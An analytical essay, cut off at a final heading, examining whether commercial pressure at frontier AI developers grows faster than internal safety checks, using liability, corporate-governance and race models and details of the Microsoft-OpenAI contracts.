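# Whether Commercial and Safety Stakes Rise Together at AI Developers and Weaken Internal Checks

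## The claim and the people who decide

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms compete with them. They sell access to their models, and the heads of several also warn that such models could do enormous harm. Governments have begun to set some rules, but companies still largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to use in-house or sell.

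Some critics argue that this arrangement fails just when it matters most. They say that danger and money rise together, because the same gains in capability make a model both more dangerous and more valuable. They also say that, as both rise, the people who could stop a decision lose power because of the money faster than they gain it because of the danger.

Developers don't much dispute the first part of the claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, more or less set it out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He explained that smarter models have higher economic value, so developers' spending on them rises about tenfold a year even though the cost of any given level of intelligence falls about fourfold. He also expected that Anthropic's models would, perhaps within the year, be able to help an unskilled person do weapons work that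 now takes a PhD in virology. Without safeguards, that would raise the number of people capable of such work from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

But he also thought Anthropic could block this narrow set of tasks without hurting the product's sales. If so, the model's danger and its value rise together, but adding the block costs very little. The first part of the argument therefore has to hold for decisions, not just for models. In computer security, a block looks harder to add without losing sales. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, in some runs for under $50. A company defending its network would pay for the same skill that an attacker wants, and a filter cannot easily allow one use and block the other.

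The critics' conclusion needs both parts of the claim, and either could be true without the other. The first can be true and the second false because danger can also strengthen resistance. It alarms the safety staff, gives directors a better reason to risk a fight, and attracts regulators and lawsuits. If the money at stake doubles and the board's willingness to refuse it doubles too, the board still refuses. If only the second part is true, commercial interests would prevail mostly in decisions about matters such as advertising, where few lives depend on the result.

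### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer's testers find that its newly finished model gives novices real help in growing a dangerous virus. The safety team asks for eight more weeks to build filters. It estimates the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people at 1 in 1,000 if the company releases the model now, and at 1 in 5,000 if the company waits. By those estimates, waiting would reduce expected deaths from ten to two.

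The *safety stakes* of a decision are the expected harm to people outside the company that depends on the decision, here eight deaths. The *commercial stakes* are the revenue, valuation, partner business and employee wealth that depend on it. In this example, the delay would cost $400 million in sales, annoy a cloud partner that has planned a launch around the model, and lower the price in a share sale where many employees hope to cash out.

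Both quantities are differences between two options. If a rival already sells a model that is just as helpful with viruses, waiting saves few lives, so the safety stakes shrink even though the model is as dangerous as before. Developers do reason this way. The Future of Life Institute notes that, under Anthropic's policy, a comparison with the risk from other companies' systems can play a major role in a decision to go ahead. This reasoning is sound for a single decision by one company, but if every developer uses it, each can point to the others, and nobody's decision seems to matter much.

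An *internal check* is a person or body inside the developer that can delay or stop a decision on safety grounds. In the example, the safety team is a check only if its request is binding or if someone with the power to delay the release listens to it. The model may still be released on schedule in three ways. The chief executive may hear the team's request and overrule it. The team may never object, because its members know about the share sale and persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable. Or the company may have already removed the check by disbanding the team, replacing the directors who would have backed it, or rewriting the rule that gave it a say.

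When a developer overrules an internal safety check, it tends to leave behind memos and angry former employees. Removing a check leaves reorganisations and revised documents. But if the people responsible for a check never object, they leave almost no evidence, and outsiders can't tell them apart from a team that examined the model and sincerely found it safe. Counting only overruled objections will therefore understate how often commercial interests prevailed over safety.

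### Who can say no, and who can punish a no

The chief executive can hold a model back most easily, but is also responsible for revenue. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but that is a drastic step in a dispute over an eight-week delay. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity, elects directors. Safety teams usually have the least formal power, although they know the most about the model.

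OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. xAI's policy sets risk thresholds, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach to the decision to release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the same question by scoring twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the policies don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer, who is responsible for risk and not sales, was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. Seven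 of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores rate documents, and a company's checks may be stronger or weaker in practice. Still, if a company hasn't written down who can stop a release, its safety team has little to cite in a dispute with the sales side.

The people who can punish a refusal are easier to identify. Investors can decline to fund the next model or ask for concessions in return. Cloud partners supply the computing power that the next model needs. Customers can move to a rival, often quickly. Employees with shares lose money when the valuation falls, and they can leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the staff revolted and Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into the company, was ready to hire him, according to Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands…* (2023).

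Executives say they feel this pressure. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Amodei described an "incredible" pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and its annualized revenue was $14 billion after growing tenfold a year for three years. Investors who buy in at that valuation expect the growth to continue.

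Some people can also punish a decision to release, and the second part of the argument depends heavily on how severe that punishment can be. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own safety policy. At a rate of $14 billion a year, Anthropic took in that much about every forty minutes. Lawsuits could cost far more, but they would come only after a disaster, whereas a delay loses sales from the first day.

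### Safety frameworks and public benefit corporations

Developers have mostly answered these worries with two instruments. One is the *safety framework*, a published policy specifying which model capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and the company promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A higher "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

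A framework is attractive because the company makes its promise before it knows how much money keeping it will cost. In the invented case, the safety team would only have to show that the model had crossed the threshold, without having to win an argument about $400 million. This works if the threshold is precise and doesn't change. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualifying the most important actions, including pausing development. The company also writes its own framework and can revise it. The Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

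A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money against a stated public purpose. The form mainly protects directors. Perrigo explained in a TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, that it somewhat shields Anthropic's board members from shareholder lawsuits if they sacrifice profit for the mission, but that it is unclear whether members of the public could sue them for failing to do so. Directors therefore face little legal risk whether or not they choose to wait eight weeks. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did.

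### The insiders' verdict and the race to the top

The best-known statement of the critics' case comes from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had the power to say no as members of OpenAI's board until the aftermath of Altman's dismissal and return. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, an essay for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must therefore build effective regulation now.

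They argue that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, and that self-governance failed there. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to benefit all of humanity. When it needed capital, it created a for-profit subsidiary, but the non-profit stayed in charge, and its board had a mandate to protect the mission. Within days of the events, the legal writers Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had reached much the same conclusion in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*.

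This is serious testimony, but it comes from participants who lost the dispute, and it concerns only one company. The premise that OpenAI had the best available design is also open to doubt. Its board had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive but no control over the staff's shares or Microsoft's money, so another design might better withstand those threats. The essay's claim is also more modest than the argument people often build on it. Toner and McCauley hold that self-governance is unreliable under profit pressure. Their claim doesn't require that it get worse as models become more dangerous, but the second part of the critics' argument does.

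Amodei has offered the main opposing view for years under the name "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and after a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. His favourite example, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for years without any commercial use for it, candidates liked it, and other companies then set up their own teams.

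Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet is to show that "a safer technology makes more money". If Clark is right, safety and commercial success mostly align, and internal checks face little commercial pressure. Amodei makes a weaker claim. He told Perrigo that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones, and he hopes to change those incentives. He also concedes that the race works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's report, he describes Anthropic's safety work as making the commercial pressure harder to bear, which would be odd if that work paid for itself.

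Interpretability is also a fairly easy example, because a research team costs salaries and computing time but does not by itself keep a finished model off the market. Candidates can see that a company has such a team, but they will seldom learn that the company quietly held a release for two months, so recruitment probably does not reward the costliest kind of restraint. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 commentary, adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor, and that the large developers' safety frameworks may be similar because they all face similar regulatory pressure.

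Amodei's critics mostly accept that he is sincere but deny that this settles anything. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees, but replies that Amodei was still not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Amodei's answer is that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, a factual claim that bears directly on whether commercial interests always prevail.

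### What would count as evidence

Comparing decisions is a useful way to test the first part of the claim. Evidence for it would be that the releases that cross a developer's danger thresholds also bring in the most revenue, or unlock the most partner and investor money. Dangerous decisions with little money attached would count against it. Protecting a model from theft might be one, since it costs money and brings in no revenue directly. Lucrative decisions with little danger, such as OpenAI's move to put advertisements in ChatGPT, would also count against it.

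The second part is harder to test. If it is true, objections to similar dangers should succeed when little money is at stake and fail when a lot is, and checks should work less well as the commercial and safety stakes both grow. One failed check does not establish this, since checks also fail over small sums, and one costly delay does not refute it. The best evidence against it would be a series of cases in which developers accepted larger commercial sacrifices as their models became more dangerous, without a law or a rival's misfortune lowering the cost. The clearest evidence of a race to the top would be a rival copying an expensive restraint before any regulator asked for it.

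Companies announce the sacrifices they make, but outsiders usually learn of overruled objections from leaks, lawsuits and people who have left. When the people responsible for a check never object, the best available evidence is indirect, such as a company loosening a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

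## Theories of when commercial pressure outgrows resistance

The second part of the critics' argument depends on how fast commercial pressure and resistance each grow as models become more capable. This dependence can be expressed precisely with simple algebra.

Let k be a model's capability. Suppose the commercial pressure on a release decision is p·k^a and the resistance to it is r·k^b. Then p and r are the levels of pressure and resistance when k is 1, and a and b determine how fast each grows with k. An internal check holds as long as resistance exceeds pressure.

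If p = 1, a = 1.5, r = 4 and b = 1, then at k = 4 pressure is 8 and resistance is 16, so the check holds. At k = 16, both equal 64. At k = 25, pressure is 125 and resistance is 100, so the company releases the model over the safety team's objection, even though the check had worked for years and nobody had weakened it.

Swapping the values makes pressure 4k and resistance k^1.5. The check then fails at k = 4, where pressure is 16 and resistance is 8. It holds above k = 16, and at k = 25 resistance is 125 and pressure is 100. This company is careful only with its dangerous models, not its weak ones.

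In both cases the company has *correlated stakes*, meaning that decisions with larger safety stakes also tend to have larger commercial stakes. The correlation is equally strong in both, but the outcomes are opposite, so the critics need to show that the exponent a is larger than the exponent b. If the exponents are equal, whichever force starts out stronger stays stronger at every level of capability.

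The same algebra gives a rough estimate of a reform's effect. In the first case, doubling the resistance at every level of capability (r = 8 instead of 4) moves the point of failure from k = 16 to k = 64. If capability quadruples every year, the reform delays failure by one year. Raising b, so that resistance grows faster with capability, can change the outcome permanently. California's fine of at most $1 million per violation has an exponent of zero because it doesn't grow with capability.

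Nobody has measured a or b, and there is no reason to expect either force to follow a smooth curve. Resistance probably jumps when a legislature passes a law or a test result frightens the board, and pressure probably jumps during a funding round. The model still helps sort the theories below, because each gives a reason why one force might grow faster than the other.

### A company can lose only what it has

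Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people behave when they are "judgment-proof," meaning they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 in damages the same as one that would bring $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

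From society's point of view, a company should go ahead only if the benefit exceeds the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A company that seeks only to maximise its expected wealth, and whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause, replaces the expected harm in this calculation with the probability of an accident multiplied by its assets.

Suppose that releasing a model is worth $5 billion to its developer and carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the developer's gain. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so it expects to lose $1 billion and releases the model. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could lose the full $1 trillion, so it expects to lose $10 billion and holds the model back, if courts would make it pay for all of the harm. A developer worth $500 billion would break even, since 1%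 of its value equals the $5 billion gain.

Contrary to the usual worry about investors, a high valuation can make a company careful, because the more investors have put in, the more they stand to lose. Shavell proved a general version of this for strict liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it even if they were careful. In his model, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level their care rises with their assets.

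The effect ends once the possible harm exceeds the company's value, because the owners cannot lose more than that. Beyond this point, fear of liability grows only as fast as the company's value, however dangerous its models become. The company will release a model if the gain, as a share of the company's value, is larger than the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the harm in the example rises to $10 trillion and the gain to $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the $1.75 trillion developer expects to lose only $17.5 billion, so it releases the model.

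The kind of liability also matters. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell showed that this gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because proper care removes the whole liability instead of only making an accident less likely. Even an injurer whose assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm will then take proper care. In the invented release decision, waiting eight weeks for filters cut the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Waiting therefore cuts the developer's expected payout by four-fifths under strict liability, and to zero under negligence if a court would accept the filters as proper care. But negligence gives a careful developer no reason to withhold a model that stays dangerous after every reasonable precaution, because the developer wouldn't pay for that harm.

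An argument about one person's choices may not apply to a company. In a later paper on the same problem, Shavell (2005) wrote that the model describes individuals and that many of its conclusions, though not all, should carry over to firms. At a developer, the people who make decisions often wouldn't bear the losses. An executive may have left before anything goes wrong, and an employee who sells shares keeps the money whatever happens later. If a release adds $50,000 to the price of that employee's shares this year, the chance that the company will go bankrupt in five years gives the employee little reason to oppose it.

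Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers would be unable to pay a $20 billion court judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay and that many of the startups could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations of $300 billion and about $60 billion soon went out of date, much depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

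A high valuation also doesn't guarantee that a developer could compensate victims. Trout points out that most of a startup's assets are things like algorithms, a brand and the knowledge of its staff, who in California can leave for a competitor at any time. A developer worth hundreds of billions before a catastrophe could have little left to pay out a week later. That would be terrible for the victims, but it doesn't much weaken the owners' incentive to prevent a catastrophe, since they lose the value whether or not victims are paid.

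Trout started out thinking that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem but came to doubt it. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if the law required their companies to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. One reason comes from a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout summarises. A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its present assets, so it wants to survive, and how much care it takes over safety depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. It may take even more care than is efficient if the main threat is a lawsuit, but it takes less than Shavell's argument alone would imply if the main threat is poor sales.

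For a startup spending far more than it earns, a late product is a much more immediate threat than a lawsuit. So checks should fail first at financially weak developers, and a rich company should find it easier to wait eight weeks. Amodei's description of the pressure to survive economically fits this account better than one that blames greedy investors.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, assumed that shareholders, unlike Shavell's injurers, care about the people harmed, and asked why their companies might behave badly anyway. They used the term *amoral drift* for the process by which market pressure leads a public company to drop its social commitments.

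In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. Clean production is better for society because the polluting option is worth only $90 after subtracting the damage. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight between 0 and 1, but only in decisions they feel responsible for. A shareholder votes for clean production if this weight is larger than the extra profit divided by the damage, which here is $50/$60, or about 0.83.

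This condition leads to the same conclusion as the growth model. Larger stakes do not in themselves favour either side when shareholders vote. If the extra profit and the damage both become a thousand times larger, the ratio is still five-sixths and everyone votes as before. If the damage doubles and the extra profit stays the same, a weight of five-twelfths is enough, and more shareholders vote for clean production.

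A takeover changes this. Suppose everyone expects the board to choose clean production, so the shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder that cares only about money makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from their owners, valuing the company at $120. The bidder also announces that after gaining control, it will force out the remaining shareholders at a $110 valuation.

Each small shareholder now has reason to sell. If the bid fails, they will have sold at $120 and can buy back at $100. If it succeeds, they will have received $120 instead of $110. Each also reasons that their few shares will almost certainly not decide the matter, so the pollution won't be their doing. Everyone sells, including those who would have voted for clean production, and the bidder switches to dirty production and makes $30. A board that sees this coming can keep control by choosing dirty production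 itself, in which case the drift happens without a takeover.

The damage has almost no effect on the shareholder's decision because, whether it is $60 or $60,000, the shareholder multiplies it by a tiny chance of being decisive. In the theory of amoral drift, then, resistance disappears because responsibility is spread so thinly, and this should happen with small sums as well as large ones. The drift also runs in only one direction, since a well-meaning buyer would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and would then own a company that earns $100.

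Hart and Zingales concede that the unrestricted takeover market is "a thing of the past" in the United States. Delaware court decisions make it hard for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and poison-pill defences in effect make the bidder win a vote first. They think the drift survives mainly because boards wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, observed that shareholders had become much more active on environmental and social issues and sometimes pushed companies towards actions that may lower the companies' market value.

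Hart and Zingales also qualify the common view that competition drives out good behaviour. If the market price falls too low for a clean company to operate, its shareholders must choose between closing and going dirty. But the profit from going dirty has fallen too, so they give up less by refusing. Hart and Zingales add that managers and workers may care a lot about keeping the company alive, which could lead it to go dirty instead. They also mention a company whose only rival is already dirty. If it stays clean, it may lose the market to that rival without preventing any damage. They leave that case unsolved, though it most resembles the position of an AI developer.

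### Employees and suppliers with shares

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they designed their unusual boards, so a hostile bidder could not simply buy up their shares on the stock market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both companies defended themselves against the wrong people. They protected their directors from shareholders but gave large stakes in their future profits to employees with scarce skills and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power. The chapter calls these groups *superstakeholders*, meaning employee groups or suppliers that a company cannot do without and that also hold a large stake in its profits.

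Startups pay in shares because skilled people and computing power are scarce and expensive, the company doesn't earn enough to pay for them in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business with such uncertain prospects. An engineer paid only a salary gains little if the company does spectacularly well and loses a job if it fails, so the engineer prefers a steady company. Shares offer the same engineer a large potential gain, which makes taking risks more attractive. In February 2024, a sale of OpenAI employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Employees also had little reason to worry about losing their jobs, since competitors were eager to hire.

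A superstakeholder can make an *exit threat*, a credible threat to leave and take essential resources along, whereas an ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can only sell shares, complain or sue. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. A board with every legal right to refuse such a threat may still give in, because refusing would leave the company without the staff and computers it needs to operate.

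The chapter's example is OpenAI's reversal in November 2023. It openly speculates that the board misjudged how much power the employees and Microsoft had, possibly because the directors were so far removed from the daily business, and says outsiders may never fully understand what happened. The mechanism doesn't depend on this guess, but the chapter applies its theory in detail to only one crisis, and its claim that Anthropic will drift in the same way is a forecast.

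The argument also has a gap, because employees can threaten to leave for any purpose. Researchers who think a release is reckless can make the same threat, and a few of the right people might be enough to stop it. Amodei's race to the top relies on a milder version of this, in which job candidates avoid careless companies. The chapter's answer is that shares make employees favour profit. That seems right for employees who expect to sell soon, but those who can't sell for ten years would lose a great deal in a catastrophe, which puts them in the position of Shavell's wealthy injurer. The date of the next share sale may therefore matter more than the number of shares, which complicates the chapter's proposal to tie share awards to safety results.

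Exit threats probably become stronger as the commercial stakes rise. Each new model needs more computing power than the last, and a higher valuation gives employees more to lose from a delay. Wealth can also have the opposite effect, since an employee who has already sold shares for millions can afford to resign on principle. The chapter doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### Races between developers

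A developer can come under pressure even if it has no investors. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI. They assumed it would be so powerful that every team would badly want to finish first and would skimp on safety if necessary. They worked out the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own precautions.

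In a simple invented example of this reasoning, two equally good developers are racing. Each values winning safely at 100, a safe win by the other at 70 and a disaster at zero. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 85. If one skips precautions while the other stays careful, it is sure to win but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so its expected value falls to 80. Each developer therefore does better by being careful as long as the other is careful.

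Now suppose the two developers detest each other, and each values a win by the other at only 20. Being careful is now worth 60, and cutting corners is still worth 80. Or suppose they are on good terms again, but there are five developers. A careful one wins only one time in five, so it can expect 76 and does better by cutting corners. *Racing to the precipice* finds that additional teams and greater enmity can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds, to its authors' surprise, that the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other. One plausible reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety might put it ahead.

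In the invented example, multiplying every number by ten does not change what the developers do. A bigger prize makes a developer less careful only if the gap between winning and watching a rival win grows faster than the fear of disaster. If a disaster counts as minus 200 instead of zero, cutting corners is worth only 40, and even the two enemies stay careful. This protection depends on the developers believing they would suffer from the disaster themselves, and it does not protect outsiders whose suffering the developers ignore.

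The model also assumes a single finish line, which fits a race to one decisive invention better than ordinary commercial competition. A company that launches its chatbot two months after a competitor can still sell plenty of subscriptions. But many people in the industry talk as if there were a finish line. Trout collects statements to this effect by the heads of the leading developers and argues that their behaviour depends on the fact that they appear to believe them. Removing financial interests from a board would not remove this pressure, because a director with no shares could still vote for a hasty release out of a sincere fear that a worse company will otherwise get there first.

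Trout argues that a race raises total research spending, but that spending on safety research may rise or fall, depending on how well it pays compared with other research. OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Developers could reliably turn such spending into better products by building larger models. Research on rare catastrophes has large upfront costs, and competitors can use many of its findings without paying, so Trout expects developers to neglect it.

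### When customers pay for safety

For more ordinary failures, the incentives look better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

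Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking loses its agency money and damages its reputation. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the others. Because part of its gain is the others' loss, each agency generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. Jack Clark of Anthropic has made a similar bet, that safer technology makes more money.

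The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on safety because everyone benefits from its spending and it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose $10 million of extra safety training would save the agencies $15 million, and the provider can bargain for half of the saving. It would receive only $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the provider and agencies together would gain $5 million. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard never lowers safety spending, and raises it if the standard is high enough. A very strict standard may lead the businesses not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market.

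Tsoy's formulas also imply that safety spending grows with the market, but more slowly. If the agencies do at least some safety training of their own and accidents per use fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, doubling the market gives the agencies' chatbots about 41% more safety data. Accidents per use then fall by about 29%, but people use the chatbots twice as much, so the total number of accidents rises by about 41%.

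None of this applies to the invented virus decision. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful. In the main version of the analysis, the provider also pays nothing for accidents and suffers no reputational damage, though an extension that makes it liable gives similar results. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but it has no particular reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger grow a virus, because the victims would mostly be other people.

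### Predictions for high-stakes decisions

The theories differ most clearly on what happens when a developer becomes more valuable. Shavell's argument implies that it should become more careful about any harm large enough to threaten a good part of its value. The Harvard chapter's argument implies that it should become less careful, because its employees and suppliers have more to lose from a delay and can do more damage by leaving. Both could be right, because employees who can sell their shares next month will mostly care about a delay, while owners who expect to hold theirs for a decade will care more about a catastrophe. If the Harvard chapter is right, objections to equally serious dangers should fail more often in the weeks before a share sale or funding round than at other times.

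The theories also differ about what happens when a model becomes more dangerous but the money at stake stays the same. Liability should make the developer more cautious as the possible harm grows, but only until the harm equals the value of the company. In Hart and Zingales's account, the effect depends on who decides. A few people who know the decision is theirs should resist more as the damage grows, while a large group in which nobody feels responsible should hardly react. So a board whose members must vote by name on each dangerous release should be a better check than one that leaves the matter to a long chain of committees.

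If the race models are right, checks should fail most often when two or more developers are nearly level and distrust each other, and they should fail even where the people in charge own no shares. A developer with a comfortable lead should find it easier to wait. If checks failed just as often at developers with a long lead, that would count against the race explanation and in favour of one of the others.

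Tsoy's model implies that a developer's safety record would be uneven. The developer would work hard on the errors that its business customers notice and pay for, and would expand this work as its revenue grew. It could therefore truthfully report a fast-growing safety budget while the part that deals with catastrophes stayed small. Testing the critics' argument requires separate figures for these two kinds of safety spending.

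## What contracts and financial filings show about the two stakes

Contracts and financial filings put dollar figures on some of the commercial stakes. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is the most revealing, because many of its terms came out in open court in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies.

### Microsoft's return on OpenAI

Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, according to the technology news site GeekWire. That was also the most Microsoft could receive, because OpenAI would pay each investor out of its profits only up to a target sum. Whatever remained would go to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that OpenAI needed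 to make $275 billion to meet every target. The non-profit also had a target, of about $6 billion.

A cap on returns limits an investor's reason to push for more profit. Once Microsoft was sure of its $92 billion, a more profitable and more dangerous model would have earned it nothing extra. But the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in just under four years. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, pointed out that the increases would come out of what was left for the non-profit. If the 20% applied to the whole $275 billion, the first year's increase would have been $55 billion. The non-profit was supposed to be the patient party, but it stood to lose a great deal from waiting, provided that OpenAI ever earned enough to leave it anything.

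Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures in court but said the return could as easily have been zero. That doesn't change how much Microsoft stood to gain or lose from OpenAI's decisions once it had invested, though it is a fair point about whether Microsoft deserved the money.

A 2025 restructuring removed the ceiling and gave the investors ordinary shares. Microsoft received 27% of the company and the non-profit 26%. OpenAI representatives testified in 2026 that the non-profit's stake was worth nearly $200 billion, so Microsoft's was probably worth slightly more, over twice the return in the memo. Microsoft now gains from every further rise in OpenAI's value, as does the non-profit, whose board still controls the company. Both would also lose more if a catastrophe destroyed OpenAI, and by Shavell's argument this should make them more careful.

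In 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive and that OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider. The Information reported that the new deal caps OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft at $38 billion. OpenAI can now threaten to take business elsewhere, and Microsoft's threats should be less effective.

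Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. By those figures, Microsoft received more from OpenAI in that one year than it had invested in the company in total, though it spent much of that money running the computers.

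### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI later explained on its website that the non-profit's board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI.

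By that description, a few directors could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology OpenAI would ever build. Microsoft had few alternatives. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

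The same declaration also had large safety stakes, because it would have let the board decide who could use an extraordinarily powerful system without first having to satisfy a commercial partner. No other known contract links commercial and safety stakes so directly, and the companies created this link themselves.

But high commercial stakes don't show whether financial incentives favored or discouraged declaring AGI. OpenAI and its other investors would have gained much of what Microsoft lost through a declaration, since OpenAI would no longer have had to share the technology. Employees with shares might have welcomed it. A board that cared only about profit could even have been tempted to declare AGI too early, though it would have had to weigh the gains against the risk that Microsoft would retaliate by withholding computing power.

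In 2023, a new agreement extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, as Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out in court, according to Luciano-Adams. The agreement also gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and the right to place 20 engineers at OpenAI, which Nadella acknowledged would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. Yet OpenAI's website still described AGI as excluded from Microsoft's licences that year. Perhaps Microsoft could see and use the technology only until the board declared AGI, but this is a guess. If it is wrong, the board already had much less power than the public believed.

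In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Under those terms, Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods. The reported $38 billion limit has since capped the payments that a declaration could affect.

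Microsoft now stands to lose less money if OpenAI declares AGI, so it has less reason to resist a declaration. A declaration would also accomplish less, because Microsoft keeps the models either way and OpenAI's board can no longer settle the question alone. The companies weakened the link between the commercial and safety stakes mainly by removing most of the power the clause gave OpenAI's directors.

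### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

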